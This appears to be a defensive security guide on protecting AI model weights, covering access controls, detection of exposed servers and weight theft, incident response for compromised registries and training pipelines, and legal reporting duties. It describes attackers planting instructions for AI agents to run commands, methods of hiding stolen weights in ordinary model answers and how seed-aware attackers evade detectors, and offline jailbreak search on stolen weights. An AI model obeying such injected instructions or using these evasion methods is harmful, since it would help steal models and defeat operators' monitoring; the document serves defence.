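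In a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights, each meant to withstand a more capable attacker. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report, says that the report identifies 38 distinct ways of attacking the weights and considers attackers from opportunistic criminals to well-funded states. The levels help a company decide how much protection it needs, but a company that ranks itself by the most advanced measure it has adopted could easily miss an open management interface.

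Thiergart and colleagues' standard, a preliminary draft for leading AI laboratories, details the fifth and highest level. It is meant to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and a budget of up to $1 billion. It would place every system that handles the weights in a sealed enclave, on a network with no outside connections, and allow only tested and signed code to run there. The attackers who mined cryptocurrency on Ray clusters were far less capable, and ordinary controls would have stopped them.

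Laboratories also have to protect more than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (July 2026) applies the same approach to research know-how, which is spread across code, documents and people's heads. A training pipeline contains some of this know-how, so an intruder there may learn something valuable without copying a model.

OpenSSF's specification is the narrowest of these sources and the easiest to put into practice, because it comes with working software. That software may still change, since Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released in October, is labeled "alpha", which normally means an early version.

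### Costs and objections

Operators' most common practical objection to giving each server its own identity is the extra administration. Forty servers need forty identities, each with a name, an owner and regular reviews, and one wrong permission can stop a server from starting. Busy teams therefore tend to go back to a single account with broad permissions. Creating each identity automatically along with its server avoids most of this work, but it requires an automated deployment process, which small teams often lack.

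Some controls also slow the systems' work. In reinforcement learning, for example, approving or signing every update to the server's weights by hand would be impractical. It is more realistic to put the trainer and the server on the same private network, authenticate the connection between them, and require a signature only when a finished model goes to the registry.

Checking a model's signature takes time because the server has to read the entire model. At 1 GB per second, a 140 GB model takes 2 minutes and 20 seconds. The delay hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks, but it matters for a service that starts new servers whenever demand rises. Checking several files at once shortens it.

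Requiring two people to approve each release can delay an urgent repair. NSA also recommends being able to return quickly to the last good version, which seems to conflict with a second approval. A company can do both by approving the fallback version in advance and letting one person on duty activate it.

Hardware limits and sealed enclaves are the most burdensome controls. The draft standard requires larger transfers between enclaves to be made on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make training across several sites infeasible, list the problem as an open question and ask for alternatives. The burden is justified only for models that a state would try very hard to steal.

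Most operators are better off investing in inexpensive controls: logins, a closed management network, IMDSv2 and removing unused permissions. A company that serves only unmodified public models can spend less on keeping the weights secret, but it still has to control who can replace them.

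## How to detect an open service, an intruder or a theft of weights

Access controls sometimes fail, so an operator also needs records and alerts that reveal an open service, an intruder or a theft of weights.

### Finding open services

A scan from outside the company's network finds addresses that respond to requests from anyone. An internal inventory lists the AI software the company runs and who is responsible for it, but neither the scan nor the inventory is complete.

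| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of the company's public addresses | Services that strangers can reach at that moment | Private networks, addresses the company has forgotten, machines that are off during the scan |
| Search of public certificate logs | Forgotten test servers with a web certificate | Servers without a certificate, or with one under an unrelated name |
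| Inventory of cloud accounts and clusters | Machines, their firewall rules and their service identities | Machines that an employee rented privately, and logins that do not work |
| Test of each function on a known server | Functions that answer without a valid key | Servers that nobody knows about |

The operator should compare the scan with the inventory and first investigate any server that appears only in the scan, because it has no known owner. A server that appears only in the inventory may be properly private, or the scan may have missed it. The operator should also scan from inside the network, because an external scan can't detect services like SAP's unprotected log server.

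A large company has reason to doubt an inventory that lists no AI software. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, published in August 2026, reports that 90% of cloud environments run self-hosted AI software.

Some servers are open only on certain paths, such as vLLM, whose key protects only part of the server. Wiz found that LiteLLM, a gateway that holds keys for several model providers, gave full access to callers whose token failed the check. The flaw was in the component that connects AI agents to outside tools. Operators should therefore test each function both without a key and with an invalid one.

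Weekly scans are too slow to be the only check, since attackers can find a new server within hours. An alert on any change to a firewall rule or listening address gives much earlier warning.

### What attackers did on decoy servers

Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Ollama and several tools for building AI agents, and studied 90 days of records. Its account is good evidence of attackers' methods, but it does not show how common each is.

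Attackers misused a LiteLLM function that lets users test a connection to a new tool. The function started whatever program the caller named. The attackers' program installed a cryptocurrency miner, then sent the reply a real tool would send, so the test appeared successful. It also deleted its installation folder while the miner kept running in memory, which left little on disk for an investigator to find.

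Other attackers sent instructions to AI agents, apparently hoping one had a tool for running system commands. If an agent followed them, its machine looked up an internet address the attackers were monitoring. Wiz inferred the instructions from the programs that ran afterwards, as it had not captured the instructions directly. After the lookup, the attackers fetched their main program from a public text-sharing site, which kept the program's code out of the application's logs.

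Some attackers clearly knew the software well. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because no file contained it. They also asked the connected model for its name, presumably to judge what the access was worth. One hid a miner in a folder named like an AI coding assistant's settings folder.

Wiz recommends monitoring which program starts which, and raising an alert when an AI server starts a command shell. This works no matter how the attacker got in, if the attacker runs a new program. It would not detect the MLflow webhook attack, in which the server itself made the request.

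### Microsoft's investigation of a LiteLLM gateway

Microsoft (2026) investigated three real intrusions. In the first, the attacker probably entered a LiteLLM gateway through the same test function that attackers targeted on Wiz's decoys. A second flaw, in the web framework Starlette, could let a caller skip the login. According to Wiz, outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine the two flaws.

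Microsoft reconstructed these steps:

1. The attacker read the gateway's settings, which included provider keys, the master key and the database password, and sent them out. The attacker's program had three transfer methods in case the network blocked one.
2. The attacker downloaded a second program into a temporary folder and ran it under a name that resembled an ordinary system service.
3. This program checked its permissions on the machine and looked for rival miners.
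4. The attacker changed processor settings to speed up mining and removed rivals' scheduled tasks.
5. With the database password, the attacker copied the gateway's model configuration and the keys it had issued to users, and sent them out in small encoded pieces.
6. The attacker added a login key to a service account and protected the planted files against deletion.

The earliest useful sign was that the gateway started shells and Python programs, which it does not need to forward requests. An alert then would have come before the mining began and the database was copied.

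The other two cases show why one type of record is not enough. Several days before the attacker ran any code, RAGFlow, a tool for searching documents with a language model, contacted an address that the attacker had supplied. This contact did not start a new program, so only network records could reveal it. The attacker later altered the application to capture each provider key as staff entered it. There was no cryptocurrency miner, so an alarm for high processor load would not have gone off.

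In the third case, an attacker used the workflow tool Kestra to collect secrets from neighbouring containers. Output from a later collection step went into Kestra's own data store, where it was less conspicuous than a new file.

All three attackers sought credentials or computing power, and Microsoft does not report a theft of weights. Microsoft could not determine from its records which flaw let the RAGFlow attacker run code, because the activity took place inside the application's own process.

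### Events that deserve an alert

The decoys, Microsoft's cases and the earlier incidents suggest a fairly short list of alerts.

| Event | Record needed | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| A model server or gateway starts a shell or a download tool | Programs started on the machine | Maintenance by an administrator |
| An unknown account or address submits a job | The training system's job history, copied elsewhere | A new employee or an automated test |
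| Someone adds a notification address to the registry | The registry's own log | A new link to another company system |
| An unusual program calls the metadata service | Programs and connections on the machine | Updates, backups, monitoring tools |
| A serving identity lists models, or reads one it does not serve | Reads of stored files | A new release, or an identity shared between servers |
| A stored model changes outside the release process | Writes to the registry, and fingerprints of approved versions | An urgent repair |
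| Someone switches off logging | Administrative log | A planned change |

Elastic's *Unusual Linux Process Calling the Metadata Service* describes a ready-made rule for detecting the fourth event. The rule learns which programs normally call the service and flags others. It runs every 15 minutes, but the attack on Sysdig's LMDeploy decoy lasted eight minutes, so an intruder may have finished before the alert arrives. The rule could also miss server-side request forgery, because the call then comes from the model server, which may legitimately need credentials.

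A different alert can detect the next step, the use of stolen credentials. AWS warns customers when a host outside its cloud uses temporary credentials issued to one of their machines. Classmethod's *Amazon GuardDuty Can Now Detect Misuse of Leaked Amazon ECS Credentials* reports that AWS has extended this type of warning to containers. A thief who uses the credentials on the original machine doesn't trigger the alert.

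Narrow permissions make alerts more reliable. If a server's identity can read only one model, an attempt to read another fails and rarely has an innocent reason. An operator can also store a decoy model or credential that no system uses, so any use of it is suspicious. According to OffSeq, researchers ran a decoy tool server between May and July 2026 and later saw three stolen credentials in use on an AWS account.

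### Records that are off by default

The most important record for detecting a theft of weights is the log of who read which file. The major cloud platforms do not keep this log unless the customer turns it on.

| Platform | Recorded by default | Off until the customer enables it |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Changes to settings and permissions, access to BigQuery data | Reads and writes of stored files |
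| AWS | Management operations, searchable for 90 days | Reads and writes of stored files, calls to inference endpoints, operations in training sessions |
| Azure Machine Learning | Creation of resources and other management operations | Detailed logs, including reads and changes of models in a registry |

Cost is a common reason for these defaults, because busy storage produces enormous logs. But a server may read its model only when it starts, so model files may generate few records. AWS charges extra for these records but lets customers limit them to particular resources, so logging only the buckets that hold weights should be affordable for most companies.

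Azure's registry logs are especially useful because, according to Microsoft, they include the user's identity and the model's name and version. Microsoft's recommended alerts for Azure Machine Learning are less helpful because they cover failed deployments, high quota use and unusable machines, none of which points to an intruder.

Logs can be incomplete even when they are enabled. AWS records that someone performed a training operation on SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, but hides the operation's contents. Google Cloud generates no audit logs for publicly accessible resources, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, so an operator who accidentally makes a bucket of models public has no audit log of who copied them.

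The names and severity ratings of ready-made alerts can mislead too. AWS's *GuardDuty IAM finding types* lists an "Exfiltration" alert that covers management operations, such as copying a whole database, but not ordinary file downloads. GuardDuty also rates switching off an account's main log as "low" severity by default, which is much too low for a company with private models.

### A worked example with a 140 GB model

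Suppose a server reads one 140 GB model when it starts and sends out about 2 GB of answers a day. The operator sets three alarms:

- **Second model:** the server's identity reads a model other than its own.
- **Outgoing volume:** more than 5 GB leaves the server in a day.
- **Read without a start:** the identity reads a model although no server has just started.

| Theft | Second model | Outgoing volume | Read without a start |
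|---|---|---|---|
| 40 models from storage, sent out through the server in a day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The server's own model, from its disk, in a day | No | Yes | No |
| The server's own model, downloaded elsewhere with stolen credentials | No | No | Yes |
| The server's own model, from its disk, at 2 GB a day | No | No | No |
| An adapter of 200 MB that the server uses, from its disk | No | No | No |
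| An adapter of 200 MB that belongs to another server, from storage | Yes | No | Yes |

The theft in the third row is the easiest to overlook because the copy does not pass through the server's connection. It appears only in the log of file reads, if that log is enabled.

The slow theft in the fourth row takes 70 days. An additional limit of 90 GB over any 30 days would detect it after about 15 days, when 30 GB had left. That may still be too late. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards could shrink it at least sixteenfold with little loss. Here that would be less than 9 GB, so a volume alarm set near the model's full size is nearly useless.

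Slowing a thief still helps because it gives the defender more chances to detect the theft. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection per day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, a one-day theft goes undetected 95% of the time, but a 30-day theft does so only 21% of the time.

The destination of traffic is a better sign of adapter theft than its volume. The 200 MB file equals a tenth of a normal day's traffic, so an alarm sensitive enough to detect it would also go off on every busy day. If the server should send data only to its gateway, a connection to any other address should trigger an alert, however small the transfer. Such an alert would also have exposed the LiteLLM attacker's small encoded pieces.

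A hard limit on outgoing data gives a firmer guarantee than an alarm. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB. But 10 GB is enough for 50 such adapters, so Thiergart and colleagues combine a hardware limit with a running total of outgoing data and monitoring for hidden data.

Each release makes servers read a new model version, which can trigger these alarms, so the deployment system has to notify the monitoring system of the expected reads. Large downloads often consist of many requests, so the operator should count the models downloaded rather than the log entries.

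### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls a model server could also hide weights in its answers to users. This traffic goes to a permitted destination and may stay within normal volume. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers on a second, trusted server.

A model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the server uses random numbers to choose one. If the trusted server has the same prompt and the same seed (the value used to generate the random numbers), it can repeat the choice. An intruder who hides data in the output has to choose some different tokens, and comparing the two servers' choices reveals them.

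Even honest servers do not match perfectly, because hardware differs slightly in how it rounds numbers. Rinberg and colleagues allow for this by estimating how likely an honest server would be to choose each token. They calculate that their method would increase the time needed to steal a 1 TB model from about one day to more than 200 days.

In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested four open models and found at least one mismatch in between 41% and 87% of honest answers. They also set the earlier method, by Rinberg and colleagues, to raise an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, and it raised one on nearly all honest traffic. This was only one way to use the method, because Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time.

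The newer method adds up evidence across answers. It gives more weight to mismatches where the choice was not close, because rounding rarely causes them. A score starts at 1, rises when such mismatches are more frequent than in honest traffic, and triggers an alarm at 200. The probability of any false alarm stays below 1% however long the monitoring lasts, if the prompts, model and software remain similar to those used for calibration.

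In simulations, this method detected every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. Attackers who knew the seed could hide data where the choice between two tokens was nearly a tie. On one model, the method failed to detect these attackers within the 250 answers of each simulation, even at 0.03 bits per token, the highest rate tested on that model.

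At that rate, a thief would need about 53 billion tokens to extract a 200 MB adapter, but only about 8,400 to extract a 256-bit key. The method is therefore much better at protecting weights than passwords. It also requires a second server with its own copy of the model, which the operator must protect. No attacker in the six cases is known to have hidden weights in answers, so most operators should first enable file-read logs and restrict outgoing connections.

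### False alarms

Most contact with a public server is not an intrusion. About 1,000 sources reached the decoy tool server that OffSeq describes. Of these, 596 used its protocol but only 24 went on to attack it, so if every visitor had triggered an alert, more than 97% of the alerts would have been false alarms.

Even an accurate detection rule produces many false alarms when real intrusions are rare. Suppose a company has 40 servers and a rule that raises a false alarm on each server on 1% of days. The company would receive about 146 false alarms a year, and staff might well ignore a real one.

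Microsoft advises combining signals, because a single match may come from ordinary administration. It has more confidence in an alert if a gateway starts an unexpected program, reads secrets and contacts an unfamiliar address. In the example, requiring two independent signals on the same day would reduce the false alarms to one or two a year. The reduction would be smaller in practice, because real signals are not fully independent and one maintenance session can cause several. Requiring two signals also delays detection if an intruder triggers only one.

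Some single events, such as the use of a decoy credential or an unexplained change to a released model, still justify waking someone. The weekend delay at Hugging Face shows that an alert does little good unless it reaches someone who can act on it.

### Why missing log entries prove little

An investigator who finds no sign of theft has to check whether the logs would have recorded a theft. The operator may never have enabled logging, the logs may have expired, or the intruder may have deleted them. On a managed platform such as Vertex AI, the provider may hold the relevant records.

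Even complete logs can be ambiguous. In 2023, the incident-response company Mitiga reported that Google's storage logs used one type of event for many kinds of access, so an investigator could not tell whether someone had downloaded a file or only viewed its details. Dark Reading's *What Happened in That Cyberattack?* reported that Google acknowledged the gap and planned to look into it further, but did not consider it a vulnerability.

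A log that shows no theft is strong evidence against one only if the log would probably have recorded it. Suppose an investigator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that an intruder copied a model. Finding nothing in the log lowers that chance to about 2% if the log would have captured 90% of such thefts, but only to about 18% if it would have captured 10%.

Gaps in the evidence can also lead to claims that a theft occurred. Wiz says attackers took proprietary models and data sets in the 2025 Ray campaign, but Lumelsky and Elbaz, who investigated it, give no evidence of this.

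An operator can test in advance whether an empty log would be good evidence that no one stole the weights. Someone uses a test account to read a model file and copy it to another machine, then checks whether the logs recorded both actions.

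## What to do after an exposure

An operator who finds an open registry or model server usually knows only that an outsider could have accessed it. The operator has to stop further loss without destroying evidence of what has already happened.

### Seven steps and their order

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the logs, switch off their automatic deletion, and save the memory and disks of the affected machines.
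2. **Close the route.** They block outside access at the firewall and leave the machines running.
3. **Revoke credentials.** They cancel every key and token that the service could reach, and issue new ones from a clean machine.
4. **Establish what strangers read and wrote.** The search starts at the earliest moment the service could have been open.
5. **Verify the models.** Staff restore any model that fails the check before a server loads it again.
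6. **Notify** customers, regulators and anyone else at risk.
7. **Correct the cause,** including the reason nobody noticed it earlier.

Saving evidence comes first because later steps can destroy it. Fixing a system before saving its data can erase the contents of its memory and alert the intruder, according to CISA advice reported by TechTarget. In a workshop abstract published by NIST (2026), the security company CrowdStrike describes AI infrastructure as short-lived and often unlogged, which makes evidence harder to preserve. A platform that scales automatically may delete a model server and its disk when demand falls, so staff have to turn off automatic scaling for the affected machines.

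The operator should first save the logs and a list of open connections, which takes minutes, then block the exposed route, and copy memory and disks afterwards. A large GPU server can have 2 TB of memory, which takes 33 minutes to copy at 1 GB per second, and a thief with a 1 gigabit-per-second connection could download a 140 GB model in 19 minutes. The operator should block the route with a firewall rule, because shutting down the server would erase its memory.

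Closing the server does not cancel the credentials an intruder copied from it. If a token lasts an hour and the intruder obtained it a minute before the port closed, it works for another 59 minutes. Amazon lets customers cancel such tokens early by refusing all sessions that began before a chosen time. Staff should replace every credential the service identity could read, even if no log shows that anyone read it. They also have to remove any accounts and keys the intruder created.

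The operator revokes credentials after closing the exposed route, as NEAR AI did, so that an intruder cannot collect the replacements too. Revoking them may interrupt a training run that has been going for weeks. The operator can pause the run and keep its last checkpoint, but shouldn't leave a stolen key valid to save a few hours of computing.

The 2019 breach at the bank Capital One shows how much data stolen credentials can expose. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an attacker used server-side request forgery to get temporary credentials from Amazon's metadata service, then used them to access more than 700 storage buckets and copy the personal data of over 106 million people. The data totaled about 30 GB, less than a compressed 70-billion-parameter model. Capital One had logged the theft but learned of it from an outsider.

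The investigation has to go beyond the exposed machine. NIST's general guidance on incidents, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61 revision 3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), warns that a superficial search of other possible targets can let an incident continue there indefinitely.

Notification is the sixth step because the notice depends on what the investigation finds, but legal deadlines can pass before the investigation ends. Staff should draft the notice on the first day and send it by the deadline with what they know at that point.

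### Cutting an intruder off or watching first

If staff discover an intruder who is still active, they can cut off access at once or watch for a while, which may reveal other ways in. An intruder who loses only one of several ways in knows that someone has noticed, and may hide or do more damage through the others.

An intruder on government network devices was monitoring them for changes and had altered them so that using autocomplete would crash them. In *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03*, CISA told responders to collect evidence in an exact order and not to block addresses without asking first.

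Nelson and colleagues accept that an organisation may delay containment to gather evidence, but advise it to consult its lawyers first. They warn that the attacker may gain more rights or enter other systems during the delay.

Operators have much more reason to cut off access when an intruder can reach private weights, because the loss is permanent. If the operator limits outgoing traffic to 10 megabits per second and watches for two hours, the intruder can still send out 9 GB. That is enough for 45 adapters of 200 MB each, or for a 140 GB model compressed sixteenfold. Without the limit, the intruder could take several full models in the same time.

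Watching an intruder instead of cutting them off is defensible only if the operator has first made the private models unreachable, or if the intruder can reach only public ones. If no intruder is known to be inside, the operator should close the service immediately. Staff cutting off an intruder should close all known entrances at the same time. At Hugging Face, for example, shutting down one machine would have left the agents' copies running on others.

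These choices are hard to weigh for the first time during an incident. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Its *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026) explains that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan sets out what to do with the system in the meantime. The guidebook's list of things to prepare includes the choice of "surveillance vs. interdiction".

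### After someone has copied the weights

The owner cannot get copied weights back. It can ask websites to remove a published copy, and it can identify exact duplicates by their file hash. The hash will no longer match if the thief has trained the model further or even just compressed it.

The theft also makes the live service easier to attack. An attacker who tests forbidden requests on a live service has to make many attempts, which the provider can see and limit. With the weights, the attacker can work offline and calculate which change to a prompt would most increase the probability of a forbidden answer. Prompts found this way may work on the live service because it runs the same model. Similarly, someone who steals a fraud detector can adjust a fake transaction until the copy accepts it, and only then submit it to the bank.

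The owner should assume that attackers now know the model as well as its developers do, and should test it with that in mind. Staff can run the same calculations on the weights that an attacker would, to see which attacks still get through. Filters that run separately from the model help, unless the thief copied them too, which may have happened if the company kept them in the same registry as the model.

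Replacing the live model with a newly trained one can make attacks developed on the stolen copy less effective, but attacks found on one model often work on a similar one. Responders also need to consider the training data. The Coalition for Secure AI lists model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's responses, and a thief can attempt this offline with no query limit.

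### Checking a registry that strangers could change

If strangers could write to the registry, staff have to compare every model with a trusted fingerprint or signature, even models that seem untouched. The fingerprint or signature must come from outside the registry, because an intruder who replaced a model could also have replaced a fingerprint stored beside it. Staff also have to check everything a server loads with the weights, such as settings, program files and the container image.

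Staff also need to compare the registry's version labels with the release records, because an intruder can change which model is served without altering any files. Many registries use a label such as "production" to mark the version that servers should load. If an intruder moves this label to an old version with known weaknesses, all the fingerprints and signatures remain valid.

A match also shows only that the copy now in the registry is unaltered. An intruder could have replaced a model on Tuesday and restored the original on Thursday, and a server that started on Wednesday would still be running the altered version. Staff have to check the files on every server that loaded a model during the exposure, or rebuild those servers.

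A company with no fingerprints can look for an older copy of the model, such as an offline backup or the original output of the training job. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. If no trustworthy copy exists, the remaining option is to retrain the model, because testing its behaviour may miss a hidden change.

### Checking a training pipeline that strangers could change

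A writable training pipeline is harder to confirm as untampered, because a small change to the training data or code affects every model trained afterwards. Staff first establish the earliest time an outsider could have gained access, then compare the data sets, code, job settings and checkpoints with copies made before then.

Suppose a company is training a model on 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour each, or $48,000 a day. At the end of day 26, it discovers that strangers could have had access since day 12. Its last trustworthy checkpoint is from the end of day 11. Resuming from that checkpoint would cost $720,000 for 15 repeated days of training, compared with about $1.25 million to repeat all 26 days.

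The company can avoid both if it can prove that nobody altered the run. Fingerprints of the data, code and checkpoints, sent to a separate store as the job ran, are good evidence if the intruder could only change stored files. They prove much less if the intruder could run programs on the training machines, because the intruder could then have altered the weights in memory before the job saved them, and the fingerprint would match the altered version.

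Staff have to clean the training data before retraining, since a second run on the same altered data would reproduce the problem. Ordinary fine-tuning on good examples may not remove a hidden behaviour. Models tuned from a suspect checkpoint or trained on its answers are also suspect, and staff can find them only if the registry records each model's origin.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends restoring or retraining from trusted baselines, then testing performance and fairness before the model goes live. Its sample procedure for altered training data is to scan for anomalies and have a person review the scores. A careful attacker would try to make altered examples look normal, so a clean scan does not rule out tampering. Comparing the data with fingerprints taken before the intrusion gives much better evidence.

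### An invented incident, hour by hour

A company stores 12 private models of 20 GB each in one registry. On June 10 at 9 a.m., a routine external scan finds that the registry accepts requests from anyone. A firewall change on June 1 at 9 a.m. had opened it, so the exposure has lasted nine days. The registry keeps logs for only six days, so no logs remain for the first three.

| Hours after discovery | What the company knows | What it decides, and why |
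|---|---|---|
| 0 | Strangers could read and write all 12 models | It copies the logs and stops their deletion at once, because the oldest hour disappears every hour |
| 0.3 | No sign yet of an active intruder | It blocks outside access instead of watching, and stops all servers from loading models |
| 2 | Copies of the registry's disk and memory are complete | It revokes the registry's storage keys and every upload token, and refuses old sessions |
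| 5 | Eleven models match fingerprints from the build system; one file of model 7 does not | It isolates the servers that run model 7, because no release record explains the change |
| 12 | An unknown address downloaded all of model 3 on June 6 | It records a theft, and asks the model's developers to test the live service against an attacker who has the weights |
| 20 | The changed file contains code, and two servers loaded it on June 5 | It treats both servers as compromised, replaces all their credentials and rebuilds them |
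| 30 | Billing records show 31 GB of unexplained outgoing data in the three unlogged days | It concludes that strangers copied at most one more complete model in that time |
| 44 | The two servers handled requests from about 3,000 people | It notifies the data protection authority and its customers |
| 60 | A backup of model 7 matches the fingerprint, as do the files on all other servers | It restores the model, and opens the registry only to a private network with a login |
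| 72 | An outside test can no longer reach the registry | It completes a first report and lists the open questions |

According to the storage provider's records, model 7 was changed on June 2, during the unlogged period, which is why the logs show no write to the file. An employee could have made the change without recording it, but the company was right to isolate the servers before asking employees, because a false alarm would have meant only a few hours of lost service.

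At hour 20, analysts examined the file on an isolated machine without loading it. The identity used by the two servers could read the registry but had no access to the training pipeline, so the company did not need to retrain anything. If the servers and the pipeline had shared an identity, the company would have had to check every training job since June 5.

Each model is 20 GB, so the 31 GB in the billing records is enough for only one complete model and part of another. The intruder could not have compressed the models first, because they could download from the registry but not run programs on it. The records don't show which models these were, so the company has to assess the possible loss of every model that the log doesn't already show as stolen.

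The notice to customers should keep exposure, compromise and theft apart:

> From June 1 until we closed access on June 10, anyone on the internet could read or replace the 12 models in our registry. On June 2, an intruder replaced a file belonging to model 7. Two of our servers ran the altered file from June 5 to June 10, and the intruder may have read requests sent to them. We recommend replacing any password or key you included in those requests. Someone also downloaded model 3 on June 6. We have no download records from before June 4, but enough data left our systems before then to make up one more complete model. We do not know whether another model was taken or, if so, which one. Model 7 is offline, and we will restore it only from a copy that we have verified. We found no changes to the other 11 models. We will write again by June 17.

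A company's statement that it had "no evidence of misuse" would reassure readers even though three days of evidence are missing. The statement would be true of many of the models, and the company would be more comfortable writing it.

For a lasting fix, the company needs to do more than correct the firewall rule. It also needs to find out who can make such a change, why no alert followed it, and why logs were kept for only six days. The Coalition for Secure AI advises holding this review within one to two weeks of resolving the incident. CISA's report on a real break-in at a US federal agency found that the agency had never tested its response plan and had not continuously reviewed its security alerts.

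### Current guidance

No single document covers an incident like this one from beginning to end.

| Guidance | Most useful for | Main gap for stolen or altered models |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's SP 800-61, revision 3 | Priorities, containment, checks before restoring | General advice, without steps for weights or training jobs |
| CISA's AI collaboration playbook | Sharing information about attacks on AI | Little help with containment or recovery |
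| Coalition for Secure AI's framework | Copies of weights as evidence, return to earlier versions, stolen cloud credentials | No sample procedure for copied weights |
| CISA's directive BOD 26-04 | A timetable for the first 72 hours | Starts from a listed software flaw |

Nelson and colleagues deliberately left out detailed instructions because, they explain, methods change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed publication. Their guidance is therefore best used to check that a company's own plan is complete. NIST may add to it. At a workshop in May, Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, asked whether the existing guidance is sufficient and proposed updates for attacks on AI, in which they include model theft. Nelson (2026) also discussed such changes there, in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*.

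CISA's playbook, published in January 2025, describes how AI companies can voluntarily share incident information with the agency and its partners. Raunak and Cihon quote the playbook's definition of an incident, which includes an event that "imminently jeopardizes" an AI system's confidentiality or integrity. An open registry would plausibly qualify even before anyone has proof of an intruder. A company could then warn others early, which would have helped other SGLang operators after the NEAR AI break-in.

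The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry group that works under the standards body OASIS Open. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced the group's incident framework and its guide to signing models. The two complement each other because responders can check a suspect model against its signature. The framework also assigns decisions in advance. The incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and an engineer does so after consulting the lawyers.

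The framework is inconsistent about the first step, however. Its general advice is to make forensic copies, including copies of the weights, before containment. But its sample procedure for credentials stolen through a metadata service starts by isolating the machine and disabling the keys, and has no step for saving memory. Isolating the machine need not erase its memory, but a hurried engineer following the procedure could shut the machine down and lose it. The framework lists model theft as a type of incident, yet most of its six sample procedures deal with altered data or malicious prompts.

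BOD 26-04 gives the most specific time limits. CISA (2026) issued the directive on June 10 to make federal agencies fix the most dangerous flaws first. It binds civilian agencies but not their contractors, though *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) reports that agencies have to review their contracts. For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also perform forensic triage, a quick check for whether someone has already exploited the flaw. CISA's catalogue refers agencies to these requirements for the MLflow webhook flaw.

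Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the timetable in CISA's accompanying guidance. All times run from the moment CISA lists a flaw as exploited:

- within 2 hours, decide whether triage is necessary, and set up communication that does not depend on the affected systems
- between 2 and 24 hours, save memory and other short-lived evidence, then install the fix
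- between 6 and 24 hours, begin containment
- between 24 and 48 hours, look for unauthorised access, movement to other systems and theft
- between 48 and 72 hours, write a report and decide on further steps

This is a sensible pattern for a company to copy, but containment should begin in less than six hours when anyone can read the registry. The timetable also depends on a catalogued flaw. A misconfiguration, such as a mistaken firewall rule, has no catalogue number, so the company has to start the timetable itself when it discovers the problem.

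### Legal reporting duties

Four sets of rules are especially relevant to AI companies in late 2026, and none of them covers every theft of weights.

| Rules | Who must report | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Organisations responsible for personal data under EU law | A breach of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
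| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | A serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, including removal of its weights | 5 days for the first report |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Access to, or change or removal of, weights that results in death or injury, and certain other incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
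| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours |

The GDPR has the widest reach because it applies regardless of a model's size. It covers unauthorised access to personal data, or unauthorised changes to it, for example in training data or users' requests. If the risk to the people concerned is high, the company must also tell them without undue delay. The company may send the regulator information in stages, so it must still meet the notification deadline if its investigation is unfinished. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a 96-hour deadline and a requirement to report only high-risk breaches, so operators should check which version is in force.

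Weights can fall under the GDPR too. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. If someone could extract personal data from the model with reasonable effort, theft of the weights may be a breach of that data. A company can hardly show that a risk is unlikely if poor logs leave it unable to tell what was taken.

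The EU code is the only one of the four that expressly covers the removal of weights without also requiring an injury. It is voluntary, and its security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk". The EU's AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act requires providers of such models to report serious incidents, which it defines as those that harm people, critical infrastructure, property or the environment. Theft alone does not clearly meet that definition, so a provider that has not signed the code has a weaker duty to report it.

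SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish how they protect unreleased weights. But if someone stole a full copy of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft as such unless it led to a death or injury.

New York's RAISE Act sets a deadline of 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), but it probably doesn't close this gap. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered theft of weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments aligned the Act with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

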